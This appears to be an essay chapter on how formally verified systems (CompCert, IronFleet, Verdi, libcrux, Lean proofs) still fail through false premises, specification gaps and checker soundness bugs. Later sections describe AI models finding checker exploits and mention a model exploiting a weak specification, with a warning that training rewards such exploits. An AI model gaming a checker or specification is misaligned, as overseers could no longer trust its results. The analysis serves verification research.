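*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) shows how much random testing can miss. Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, wrote a random tester for one part of LLVM, fixed the five bugs it found and lost interest when new ones became rare. Months later he tested LLVM's code for AMD graphics processors in a similar way. When that search also slowed down, he had AI agents read the code instead. They reported a plausible bug every four minutes, and almost two a minute in the code for x86 processors. Many were minor, and some were probably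 not bugs, since Lebar had examined only about 30 of them. One serious bug allowed LLVM to split a single indivisible write to memory into two, which might occasionally corrupt data when several parts of a program run at once. Lebar thought random testing would have had great difficulty finding it.

CompCert's proof rules out rare mistakes in the optimising passes as firmly as common ones, which no number of random tests could do. But it wouldn't have ruled out Lebar's worst bug because, according to Monniaux and Boulmé, CompCert doesn't model several parts of a program running at once.

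### Where CompCert's bugs were

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs in CompCert and in two modified versions of it, one of which they helped develop. They report that none were in the verified parts. Two were in elaboration, a few were in the processor models, and most were in the last unproved steps, which expand and print the instructions.

The front-end bugs involved code that programmers rarely write. One program had an array t with three items, then declared a new t with four items and, on the same line, another array of the same size as t. C requires this other array to have four items, but CompCert used the size of the old t and gave it three.

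The printing bugs were simple slips. Some processors have instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and CompCert printed the numbers in the wrong order for some of these instructions. In one of the modified versions, it printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result. Both bugs remained for a long time because programs seldom use those instructions. A mistake in expanding memory copies was more worrying because it affected four families of processors and could make CompCert produce a faulty program without any warning.

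Some mistakes in the models did no harm. The code that replaces a shorthand instruction often overwrites a register, and the model has to list every register that might be affected. For three families of processors, these lists were incomplete, so a premise of the proof was false. The compiled programs were still correct because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct using the faulty model, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

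Monniaux and Boulmé think most of these bugs are programming errors that ordinary testing could catch, for example by printing every kind of instruction and checking the result. They note that academic researchers often work on removing axioms and the Coq-to-OCaml translation from the trusted base, though neither caused any of the bugs Monniaux and Boulmé found. The two would start by checking the models against real processors. They also consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers hit a bug in Coq by accident without noticing.

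### An axiom that was false

In a proof assistant, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by the axioms that connect CompCert's proved code to its unproved code. They also say that the current source code contains no axioms about how the unproved code behaves. Version 2.4, released in 2014, contained a false axiom of this kind, which Kang and colleagues discovered while extending the proof.

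For some calculations with 64-bit whole numbers, CompCert inserts a call to a ready-made helper function. One helper, `__i64_dtos`, converts a number such as 5.0 to the whole number 5. These are the important lines of a program that Seoul National University published to demonstrate the bug:

```c
long long __i64_dtos(float t) { return 3; }  /* takes the helper's name */

printf("%lld\n", (long long) 5.0f);          /* should print 5 */
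```

The program defines its own function with the helper's name, and that function always returns 3. The code CompCert generated called this function instead of the real helper, so the program printed 3.

An unproved OCaml routine found the helpers. The axiom stated that the helpers were correct whenever this routine succeeded. That could be true only if, among other things, the program hadn't defined its own versions of them, which the routine never checked. Coq couldn't detect the mismatch because it doesn't check the OCaml code.

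A test for contradictory premises would also have missed the problem. The axiom was untrue of the routine that CompCert used, but it was consistent with the rest of the logic, because a routine that always failed would have satisfied it.

The practical danger was small. C reserves names like `__i64_dtos` for compilers, so a program that defines one has undefined behaviour, and any output was allowed. Kang and colleagues still called it a bug because the proof depended on a false statement. In version 2.5, the developers replaced the routine with one written and proved in Coq, so they no longer needed the axiom.

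### Two files and a theorem about one

The other bug that Kang and colleagues found could affect ordinary, legal programs. Most large C programs consist of many files, which programmers compile separately and then link together. Until 2016, CompCert accepted separate files, but its theorem covered only a complete program in a single file.

The program that shows the bug has two files. In the first, a.c, the programmer declares that xptr is a pointer, that its value never changes and that another file defines it. A pointer holds the location of some other variable, so writing through it changes that variable. The important lines are:

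```c
/* in a.c */
x = 1;
*xptr = 0;               /* changes the variable that xptr points to */
printf("%d\n", x + x);   /* should print 0 */

/* in b.c */
int* const xptr = &x;    /* makes xptr point to x */
```

Since xptr points to x, the second line changes x to 0, and the program should print 0. With CompCert 2.4 it printed 2. One of the compiler's analyses looked for variables whose values could be computed before the program ran. It found no definition of xptr in a.c, so it treated the pointer as if it had never received a value. The analysis therefore ruled out that writing through xptr could change x and kept its value as 1, and the compiler replaced x + x with 2.

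The assumption would have been right if a.c had been the whole program, so the proof was valid but did not cover this program. In a pump, x might hold the controller's permission to deliver a dose, and the alarm might withdraw it through a pointer defined in another file. The controller could then keep delivering the drug even after the alarm.

Kang and colleagues could easily reuse the existing proofs for 13 of the 19 passes in version 2.4, because those passes treat each file independently. The other six depend on information about the rest of the program, so the team had to prove that an analysis gives more conservative results when it covers less of the program. This led them to the bug, because the analysis behind it gave a firmer result about xptr from one file than it could have given from both. The project took less than two person-months and exposed two bugs that years of random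 testing had missed.

### Did the verified parts have a bug?

The claim that nobody has found a bug in CompCert's verified parts can be read in two ways, and the two-file bug contradicts one of them.

The claim can mean that the proved code has never broken its theorem. In that sense it still holds, because the theorem did not cover programs in several files. But this is a fairly easy standard to meet, because proved code can break its theorem only if Coq accepts an invalid proof, an axiom is untrue of the unproved code it describes, or something goes wrong when the tools turn the Coq code into a working compiler. The false axiom in version 2.4 came close to causing such a failure, but the program that exposed it had undefined behaviour, which the theorem excludes. The absence of failures is good evidence that Coq and the other tools work, but little evidence that the theorem covers what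 people do with the compiler.

The claim can also mean that the proved code has never mistranslated a legal program, which is probably how most users would read it. In that sense it is false, because the faulty analysis was in the proved part of the compiler and silently mistranslated a legal program that a programmer had built in the normal way.

The hospital engineer needs to know whether the pump's maker uses the compiler in the way the theorem describes. Before 2016, a maker who compiled 20 files separately relied on an unstated premise, that the whole program was compiled as one file, which was false every time. The maker could have made the premise true by merging the files, but only if someone had read the theorem closely enough to see the need.

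The developers fixed the bug in version 2.5 and adopted Kang and colleagues' approach in version 2.7. According to the change log, as Seoul National University quotes it, the proof "now accounts for separate compilation and linking". The proof still assumes that CompCert compiled all the files. If the maker links its code to a library compiled with GCC, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will pass numbers to each other correctly. The theorem also treats linking as joining assembly files, whereas real linkers join machine-code files.

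### How much risk the proof removes

The covered risk is the chance that one of CompCert's proved passes would have mistranslated the pump's program if nobody had verified it. This risk is small for most products. In the 2011 tests, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about 0.005% of random programs. Real programs differ from random ones, but even a rate a hundred times higher would be only 0.5%. The engineer gave the newcomer's pump a 35% chance of an overdose despite working sensors, mainly because its programmers were inexperienced. Switching to a verified compiler would hardly change that figure. Monniaux makes a similar point, that most industries worry little about compiler bugs because their own source code contains far more bugs.

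The calculation is different for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, whose makers have already removed most of the errors from the source code. Monniaux explains that regulators may require these makers to show that the machine code matches the source code. Makers commonly use a well-known compiler with most optimisations turned off, so that people can compare its output with the source code by eye. This is expensive and produces slow programs.

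Unoptimised compilers pass nearly the same tests as CompCert, but Regehr argues that CompCert is still worth using because it produces faster code. The proof may not make an engineer who already trusts unoptimised GCC more confident that the translation is correct, but it lets her run a faster program at about the same risk.

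## Specifications and interfaces in other verified systems that failed

Specialists have maintained and tested seL4 and CompCert for more than fifteen years. Most verified systems are younger, and fewer people have looked for their faults. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three of these younger systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

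### Sixteen bugs in three systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages. Suppose the hospital keeps its pumps' dose records on three servers, so that the records survive if one server breaks down. The servers need a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on which doses to record and in what order, even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are all research prototypes. IronFleet implements MultiPaxos and Verdi implements Raft, both well-known protocols of this kind. Chapar provides a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see the consequence of a change can also see the change.

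Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation to find assumptions, guessed how each might fail, and tested their guesses with a tool that duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes. When they found a bug in one of the three systems, they looked for it in the other two. They also searched specifically for protocol bugs. The work took more than eight months.

| Where the bugs were | Number | What they could do |
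|---|---|---|
| Interface code, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk | 11 | Crash servers, lose data, return wrong answers |
| Specification | 2 | Let a faulty program pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Report a faulty program as correct, or stop verification from running |

The tool bugs were outside the part that reasons about proofs. For example, IronFleet's build program read a message reporting no errors and stopped before reading the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet couldn't start because it came with the wrong libraries. Together, these bugs made every program pass, including one that asserted something false.

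### One dose recorded twice

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerns repeated requests. Suppose a pump asks the servers to add 2 milligrams to a patient's total. The servers add it, but their reply gets lost, so the pump sends the request again. IronFleet recognises the repeated request by its number and doesn't add the dose a second time.

Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines of code, then ran the verifier again. The altered program still passed, although it would now record 4 milligrams. The specification required the servers to behave like a single machine, but it allowed that machine to execute the same request twice.

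The developers replied that they had known about this, that their definition of correctness didn't include it, and that an application could filter out repeated requests itself. They added a code comment to warn users. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect this protection. They also admitted that they hadn't noticed the gap at first.

The released version of IronFleet filtered out repeats, so the gap in the specification caused no wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier fails to catch it. They built a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling random pieces of code and checking whether the program still passes verification. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the IronFleet gap in one function and 8,015 in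 another.

### A crash at the wrong moment

Verdi's proof assumes that a server which restarts after a crash still has everything it had saved. Unproved interface code had to ensure this. Each server wrote every event to a log on its disk. After every 1,000 events, it saved a snapshot of its complete state and emptied the log. To recover from a crash, it loaded the snapshot and replayed the log.

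Verdi erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. If the server crashed in between, it kept only the log and lost everything from before the last 1,000 events. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, delete the old one and then empty the log.

Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. One of these nine also let a user inject commands into a request by including line breaks. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no interface bugs.

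One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code that Coq had generated from a proved program. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory, the limited space where a program tracks unfinished calculations. The proof didn't model that limit, so the theorem was true even though the proved code failed, as with CompCert's two-file bug.

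The proofs do seem to have prevented protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger, had far more users and did more. But all four, including mature systems that many companies rely on, had at least one protocol bug.

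A proof of the protocol alone gives less protection. Raft has a machine-checked proof, and hundreds of groups have written their own programs from its published description. Lim, of the testing company Antithesis, reports that the firm found bugs in every one of these programs it tested in 2026. The firm sells such tests, but it published its method and detailed accounts of three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, a widely used version. Raft assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. To save time, HashiCorp's program handled some messages on a separate thread, so two tasks could change the server's state at once. A server could therefore vote for two different leaders in the same election.

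### A compression program proved by AI agents

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

> For any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break a program verified in Lean. An AI agent, Claude, had a weekend to attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

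The first fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. A 156-byte file could trigger this by listing the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault.

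The second fault was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, which no theorems covered. The code accepted the size given in a header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the file. The same check would also have stopped the file that triggered the first fault.

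The compression theorem doesn't explain the absence of memory faults, because it covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and attackers send other data. Lean's design prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, so the fuzzing mainly tested the language. Fuzzing also tends to miss programs that silently compute the wrong thing, because it detects observable failures such as crashes (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*).

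### A Wi-Fi attack that broke no theorem

WPA2 is the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on it. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) listed why people had trusted the standard. For more than a decade, nobody had found an attack other than guessing passwords. Researchers had proved that the key a device and a router agree on stays secret, and had separately proved that the encryption method is secure.

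The device and the router agree on the key by exchanging four messages. When the device receives the third, it installs the key, starts numbering its packets from zero and sends the fourth. It encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If m is the unencrypted packet and k the keystream, the encrypted packet is m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the bits of the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere.

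If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the router sends the third again. An attacker can arrange this by blocking the fourth message. The device then installs the same key a second time and goes back to packet number zero, so it reuses a keystream it has already used:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out. An attacker who knows or guesses the first message can now work out the second without ever learning the key.

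Both proofs were sound, and their theorems remained true during the attack. The key stayed secret, as the first theorem guaranteed. The second theorem assumed that a device never uses the same key and packet number twice, but the first theorem didn't establish this. Its model left out when a device installs the key, so it didn't rule out installing the key again.

In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that bypassed the countermeasures they had proposed. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, nobody had yet produced a formal argument that the repairs worked, partly because the standard is more than 3,000 pages long. The paper presents the first model detailed enough to detect the 2017 attack.

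### Faults in verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic code is a good candidate for verification because the algorithms are short and have exact mathematical definitions. Karthikeyan Bhargavan helped create HACL*, a verified library that Firefox and Linux use. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that in nine years the project twice found mistakes in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C code, which is about 1,800 lines long and accompanies 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

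Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also makes a newer library, libcrux, in which only some of the code has proofs. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The same day, the security firm Symbolic Software published three bugs. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports two mistakes in the specification of an encryption algorithm and one in a proof.

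One of the specification mistakes was in a rounding rule. A program can round the result of a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 before dividing and then dropping the remainder. One function divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664 first. The next function divides by a power of two, but the specification still added 1,664. For example, when that function divides 0 by 2, the result should be 0, but the specification gave 1,664/2 = 832.

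The running code was correct, so nobody received wrong results from this mistake. The code and the specification gave different answers, so no valid proof could have linked them, and attempting one would have exposed the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even a finished proof would only have shown the code correct by the wrong definition. Nobody had completed that proof. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as verified, but its tools were set to accept the step without checking it.

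The mistake in the proof was a claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. The tools didn't check this claim either, because by default they accepted slow proofs without running them. Bhargavan writes that every change to the code must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated check that enabled the slow proofs.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a mistake about the order in which different processors store bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another, reported separately by Symbolic Software (2026), where Kobeissi works, was a digital signature check that the official standard requires but that never took effect. Kobeissi found the same types of failure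 in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

The proofs in libcrux also depend on Hax, a tool that translates the Rust code into a language for proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) warns of verification that "covers less than it appears to cover". Klaus and colleagues used Hax only on simple functions because an independent analysis had found that it sometimes changes what a program means.

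### Checking the specifications themselves

The most systematic search for specification errors re-examined one of Amazon's basic C libraries, which Amazon had verified with 169 small proofs, each covering one function. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent moving these proofs to other verification tools. The researchers reported no new bugs in the library but described six errors in the specifications, several of them at least two years old. They also found one function whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, and didn't know whether it ever went wrong in practice.

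One specification was for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. When the function reported an error, the specification was meant to confirm that the product was too large, but it checked the *sum* instead. The proof passed because Amazon, to save time, had restricted the first number to zero or the largest possible value, and with either of those the sum is too large whenever the product is. If both numbers are 2³², the product is too large but the sum is not. Priya and colleagues noticed the mistake when they removed the restriction.

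AI models now write both specifications and proofs, and several studies have measured how often the specifications miss what people meant. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model that wrote programs in Dafny, the language IronFleet uses. In 52% of the failures, the specification was too weak, and the program often still passed verification. In only 3.5%, the specification was trivial and required almost nothing. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often the model failed.

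*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models programs that contained mistakes. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the requirements. Some specifications allowed the faulty program to pass, and in more than half of these cases (82% for GPT-5.5), the program's mistake had misled the model.

This undermines the protection that Fonseca and colleagues described. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the pump's program mishandles a pause, and a 20% chance that the specification fails to cover pauses. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But if a model writes the specification after reading the program, it may copy the mistake. If the specification then misses 80% of the mistakes in the program, the chance of both rises to 4%. The engineer should therefore ask whether the specification's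 writer had seen the program.

### A starting estimate for the premises

People have found at least one false premise in each of nine verified systems: seL4, CompCert, IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, HACL*, libcrux, Amazon's C library and lean-zip. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from few cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in nine cases, it gives a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, that a tenth system has no false premise.

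That figure is rough, because the nine systems aren't a random sample. People are more likely to write about a verified system when they find something wrong with it. But systems without reported faults may be ones nobody has examined. The engineer should probably start from a low figure for the claim that every premise of a large new system holds in all circumstances. Her 85% for the newcomer's pump is reasonable only if it refers to a particular period of use.

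Over such a period, the premises are much more likely to hold. Suppose Verdi saves a snapshot once a minute and is vulnerable for 10 milliseconds each time. A crash at a random moment then has a 1 in 6,000 chance of losing data. If each of the hospital's three servers crashes once a month, the hospital can expect to lose data about once every 167 years. As with the faults in seL4, these figures don't apply if an attacker can choose when a server crashes.

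The engineer can get a better estimate than a single figure by considering each kind of premise separately. Interface code has the worst record. Fonseca and colleagues say this code is typically a few hundred lines long. If Verdi's and Chapar's interface code totaled 1,000 lines, its 11 bugs were several times the usual one to three per 1,000 lines. She should trust new interface code no more than any other untested program. For specifications, the Amazon study found about one error for every 28 proofs. However, one of those errors was in a definition that many proofs share, and Priya and colleagues wrote that they didn't know what errors remained. The WPA2 case gives no rate for theorems that leave something out, because nobody has counted the protocol proofs that turned out to be complete.

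The amount of searching matters as much as the number of faults found. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the interface code has a serious fault. If a thorough audit that would catch such a fault 80% of the time finds nothing, her credence in a fault should fall to 17% (of 100 such cases, the audit would find nothing in 60, and 10 of those would have a fault). If nobody has looked, the absence of known faults should leave it at 50%. Cryspen's library may have a longer list of known faults than competing libraries partly because a hostile firm searched it for weeks. Once developers repair those faults, the premises become more credible.

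A count of bugs is also a poor guide to harm. The wrong rounding rule in libcrux and the gap in IronFleet's specification were premise failures, but the running programs were correct, so these cases are like the sensor that reads high and closes the valve early. The byte-order mistake also counts as one bug, but it stopped people from reading their messages. To estimate the uncovered risk from a count, the engineer needs to know how often each fault occurs in use and how often it then hurts a patient, and none of these studies measured either.

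## When the proof checker itself accepts a false result

The calculations for the newcomer's and the veteran's pumps assumed that an accepted proof is valid, which let the engineer set the covered risk, b, to zero. If checkers sometimes accept bad proofs, part of b remains. Suppose an accepted proof is 100 times as likely in each of the other three cases as in case b. The engineer then divides b by 100 before rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1, and the newcomer's proof leaves a risk of 8.2% instead of 7.7%. If an accepted proof is only five times as likely in the other cases, the remaining risk is almost 17%.

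A soundness bug is a bug that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few of them in Lean. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs and began to write more and longer Lean proofs, so people had to take soundness bugs more seriously.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is almost a century old, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

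On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of a conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. It had no unproved steps, and Lean's official checker accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the same trick could also have proved the conjecture. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

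It isn't clear whether Kumar published the disproof as a demonstration. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Kumar with discovering the bug and with demonstrating that one proof can exploit faults in two checkers, which suggests that Kumar did. But *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard 2026), a warning to security specialists, describes the repository as claiming a real disproof, and Gopinathan, rather than Kumar, traced the fault three days later. None of these accounts reports what Kumar believed when publishing the disproof.

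### How two checkers accepted the same bad proof

Lean lets people define new kinds of data, such as lists and trees, and one definition can sit inside another, as when a tree keeps its branches in a list. The official checker replaces a nested definition with a simpler equivalent and checks that instead. If none of the definition's data used a parameter, the simpler version left that parameter out, and the checker never examined what was in it. Someone could put a malformed expression there and use it to derive False. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the checker, but the disproof used a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the checker.

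Nanoda did examine the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a larger piece of data, nanoda didn't verify that the expression named the right kind of data. The disproof contained an expression with this fault in the parameter, which the official checker skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was older.

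Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

A third checker wouldn't necessarily have helped. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official checker, because its author had copied that part of the design.

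### What the acceptance was worth

Suppose that a mathematician heard about the disproof on 25 July. She thought there was a 1% chance that the conjecture was false, and that if it was, this effort had a 1% chance of finding out why. That gives a genuine disproof a probability of 1 in 10,000. She also gave a 1 in 100 chance that the effort would produce an invalid disproof that the checker accepted. Once she hears that the checker has accepted a disproof, the probability that it is genuine is

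0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%.

She should therefore be 99% sure that the proof is bad, although she hasn't found anything wrong with it. This is the *modus tollens* reversal again, with the checker as the doubtful premise, and here her prior opinion of the conclusion rightly outweighs a machine-checked proof. The acceptance is still evidence, since a genuine disproof is now about 100 times as likely as before. Her credence that the conjecture is false roughly doubles, to 2%.

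Now she learns that nanoda also accepts the disproof. If nanoda would accept only one in 1,000 of the bad proofs that the official checker accepts, the probability that the disproof is genuine rises from 1% to 91%. But if whoever or whatever wrote the proof was trying to satisfy both checkers, nanoda might accept half of the bad ones, and the probability rises only to 2%. How much nanoda's acceptance should raise her confidence depends on how the author arrived at the proof, which she can't learn from either checker.

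### Bugs met by accident and bugs found by searching

Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that CompCert's developers had hit a bug in Coq by accident without noticing. This is a good argument when people are trying to write a correct proof. Soundness bugs tend to be in parts of a proof checker that ordinary proofs never use. Someone who uses one of these parts by mistake will usually get an error or a strange result, and would have to be very lucky to get the theorem they wanted.

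The argument doesn't carry over to a search that tries many candidates and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Suppose one attempt in a million triggers a bug by chance and yields the desired theorem. A team that makes 200 attempts has a 0.02% chance of accepting a bogus proof. A system that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance, and one that can read the checker's source code can look for bugs deliberately. The risk also depends on the theorem, because a search will probably find an easy proof before it finds a bug, but if the theorem is false, the search can succeed only by finding a bug.

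AI models have turned out to be good at finding ways to make proof checkers accept false results when people ask them to. In one hunt in 2026, a model found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq (formerly Coq) and none that Lean's official checker accepted. But later, on 22 July, three days before the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 (2026) to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the official checker with an AI model specialised in security and found more mistakes.

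The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Most posed little danger to anyone who followed Lean's advice to check proofs from untrusted sources with a tool called Comparator. But two, including the Collatz bug, could get a false proof past Comparator unless the user added an external checker. According to Lean's notes on a later bug, the external checker nanoda also accepted the false proof, although the developers believe that another, lean4lean, would have rejected it. De Moura, quoted by Brossard, said after the Collatz case that this would keep happening.

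One fault was outside the checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security firm Trail of Bits, while trying out an AI tool for reviewing code, found that two ways of running the same Lean function gave different results. The function extracts part of a string. If the input specifies one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return nothing. Its mathematical definition gives that result, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This trick is easy to detect because a proof that relies on compiled code has an extra axiom, and Lean can list the axioms a theorem uses.

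These examples show what models can do when asked to look for bugs, but not whether they do it unasked. In December 2026, Breitner wrote that the worry was still theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. An estimate of one chance in 100 of an accepted invalid proof is therefore probably much too high for an ordinary AI-written proof. But I hesitate to call the danger negligible, because a model in the vericoding benchmark did exploit a weak specification, and training that rewards accepted proofs rewards exploiting a checker bug just as much.

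### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

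Like the Collatz disproof, this was an AI-assisted Lean proof that appeared to settle a famous problem. But most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and the checks were far more demanding.

The communities first looked at the statement, where a slip can be hard to see. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. When the company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the result depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The Riemann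 hypothesis was much easier to check because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

The next danger was a hidden assumption. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports scanning all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce one and finding that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Trail of Bits proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have failed this test.

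A soundness bug was also possible. The checkers worked from an export of the proof, a plain data file that can't run code. This defeats attacks like the one Hulin found, which need a metaprogram to run alongside the checker. It would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, whose malformed expression survives export, so the choice of checkers mattered too. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte export in 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five first hit its step limit.

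Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, so the kind of error behind the Collatz disproof shouldn't be possible in it. An older version could neither accept nor reject the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions.

Suppose a sceptic had given Alpöge's effort a one in 1,000 chance of producing a genuine proof, and a one in a million chance of producing an invalid proof that would pass all these checks. If the proof passes them, she should be 99.9% sure that it is genuine. Even if she thought the checks were ten times easier to fool, she should be 99% sure. The mathematician who dismissed the Collatz disproof could have been following the same rule.

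The content of the proof is also evidence. A proof that exploits a checker bug doesn't need number theory, and Gopinathan could reduce the Collatz disproof to a few lines unrelated to the conjecture. Alpöge's argument recognisably builds on a method that Stepanov used for a related problem. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, and its makers checked separately that one hard estimate about primes implies the hypothesis.

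On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through two builds of the official checker and four other checkers, and all six accepted it. The short version rewrites the same argument, so it doesn't count as a second proof, but it contains much less text in which a malformed definition could go unnoticed.

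### Smaller checkers or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He thinks Lean's checker does too much. It has built-in rules for nested definitions, so a mistake in those rules can make it accept anything. Isabelle and similar systems build such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the checker. A mistake in that construction makes it fail but can't create a contradiction. Paulson admits that this work is laborious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own. For anyone who cares about soundness above all, he recommends simpler systems such as HOL Light, which also has a verified version called Candle.

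Paulson doubts that a second proof checker is much use. Systems like Lean store every proof in full so that another program can recheck it. He compares this to towing a second car everywhere in case the first breaks down, and then finding that the second won't start either. Writing on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught every mistake that Selsam's search turned up, so a second checker does help at least sometimes.

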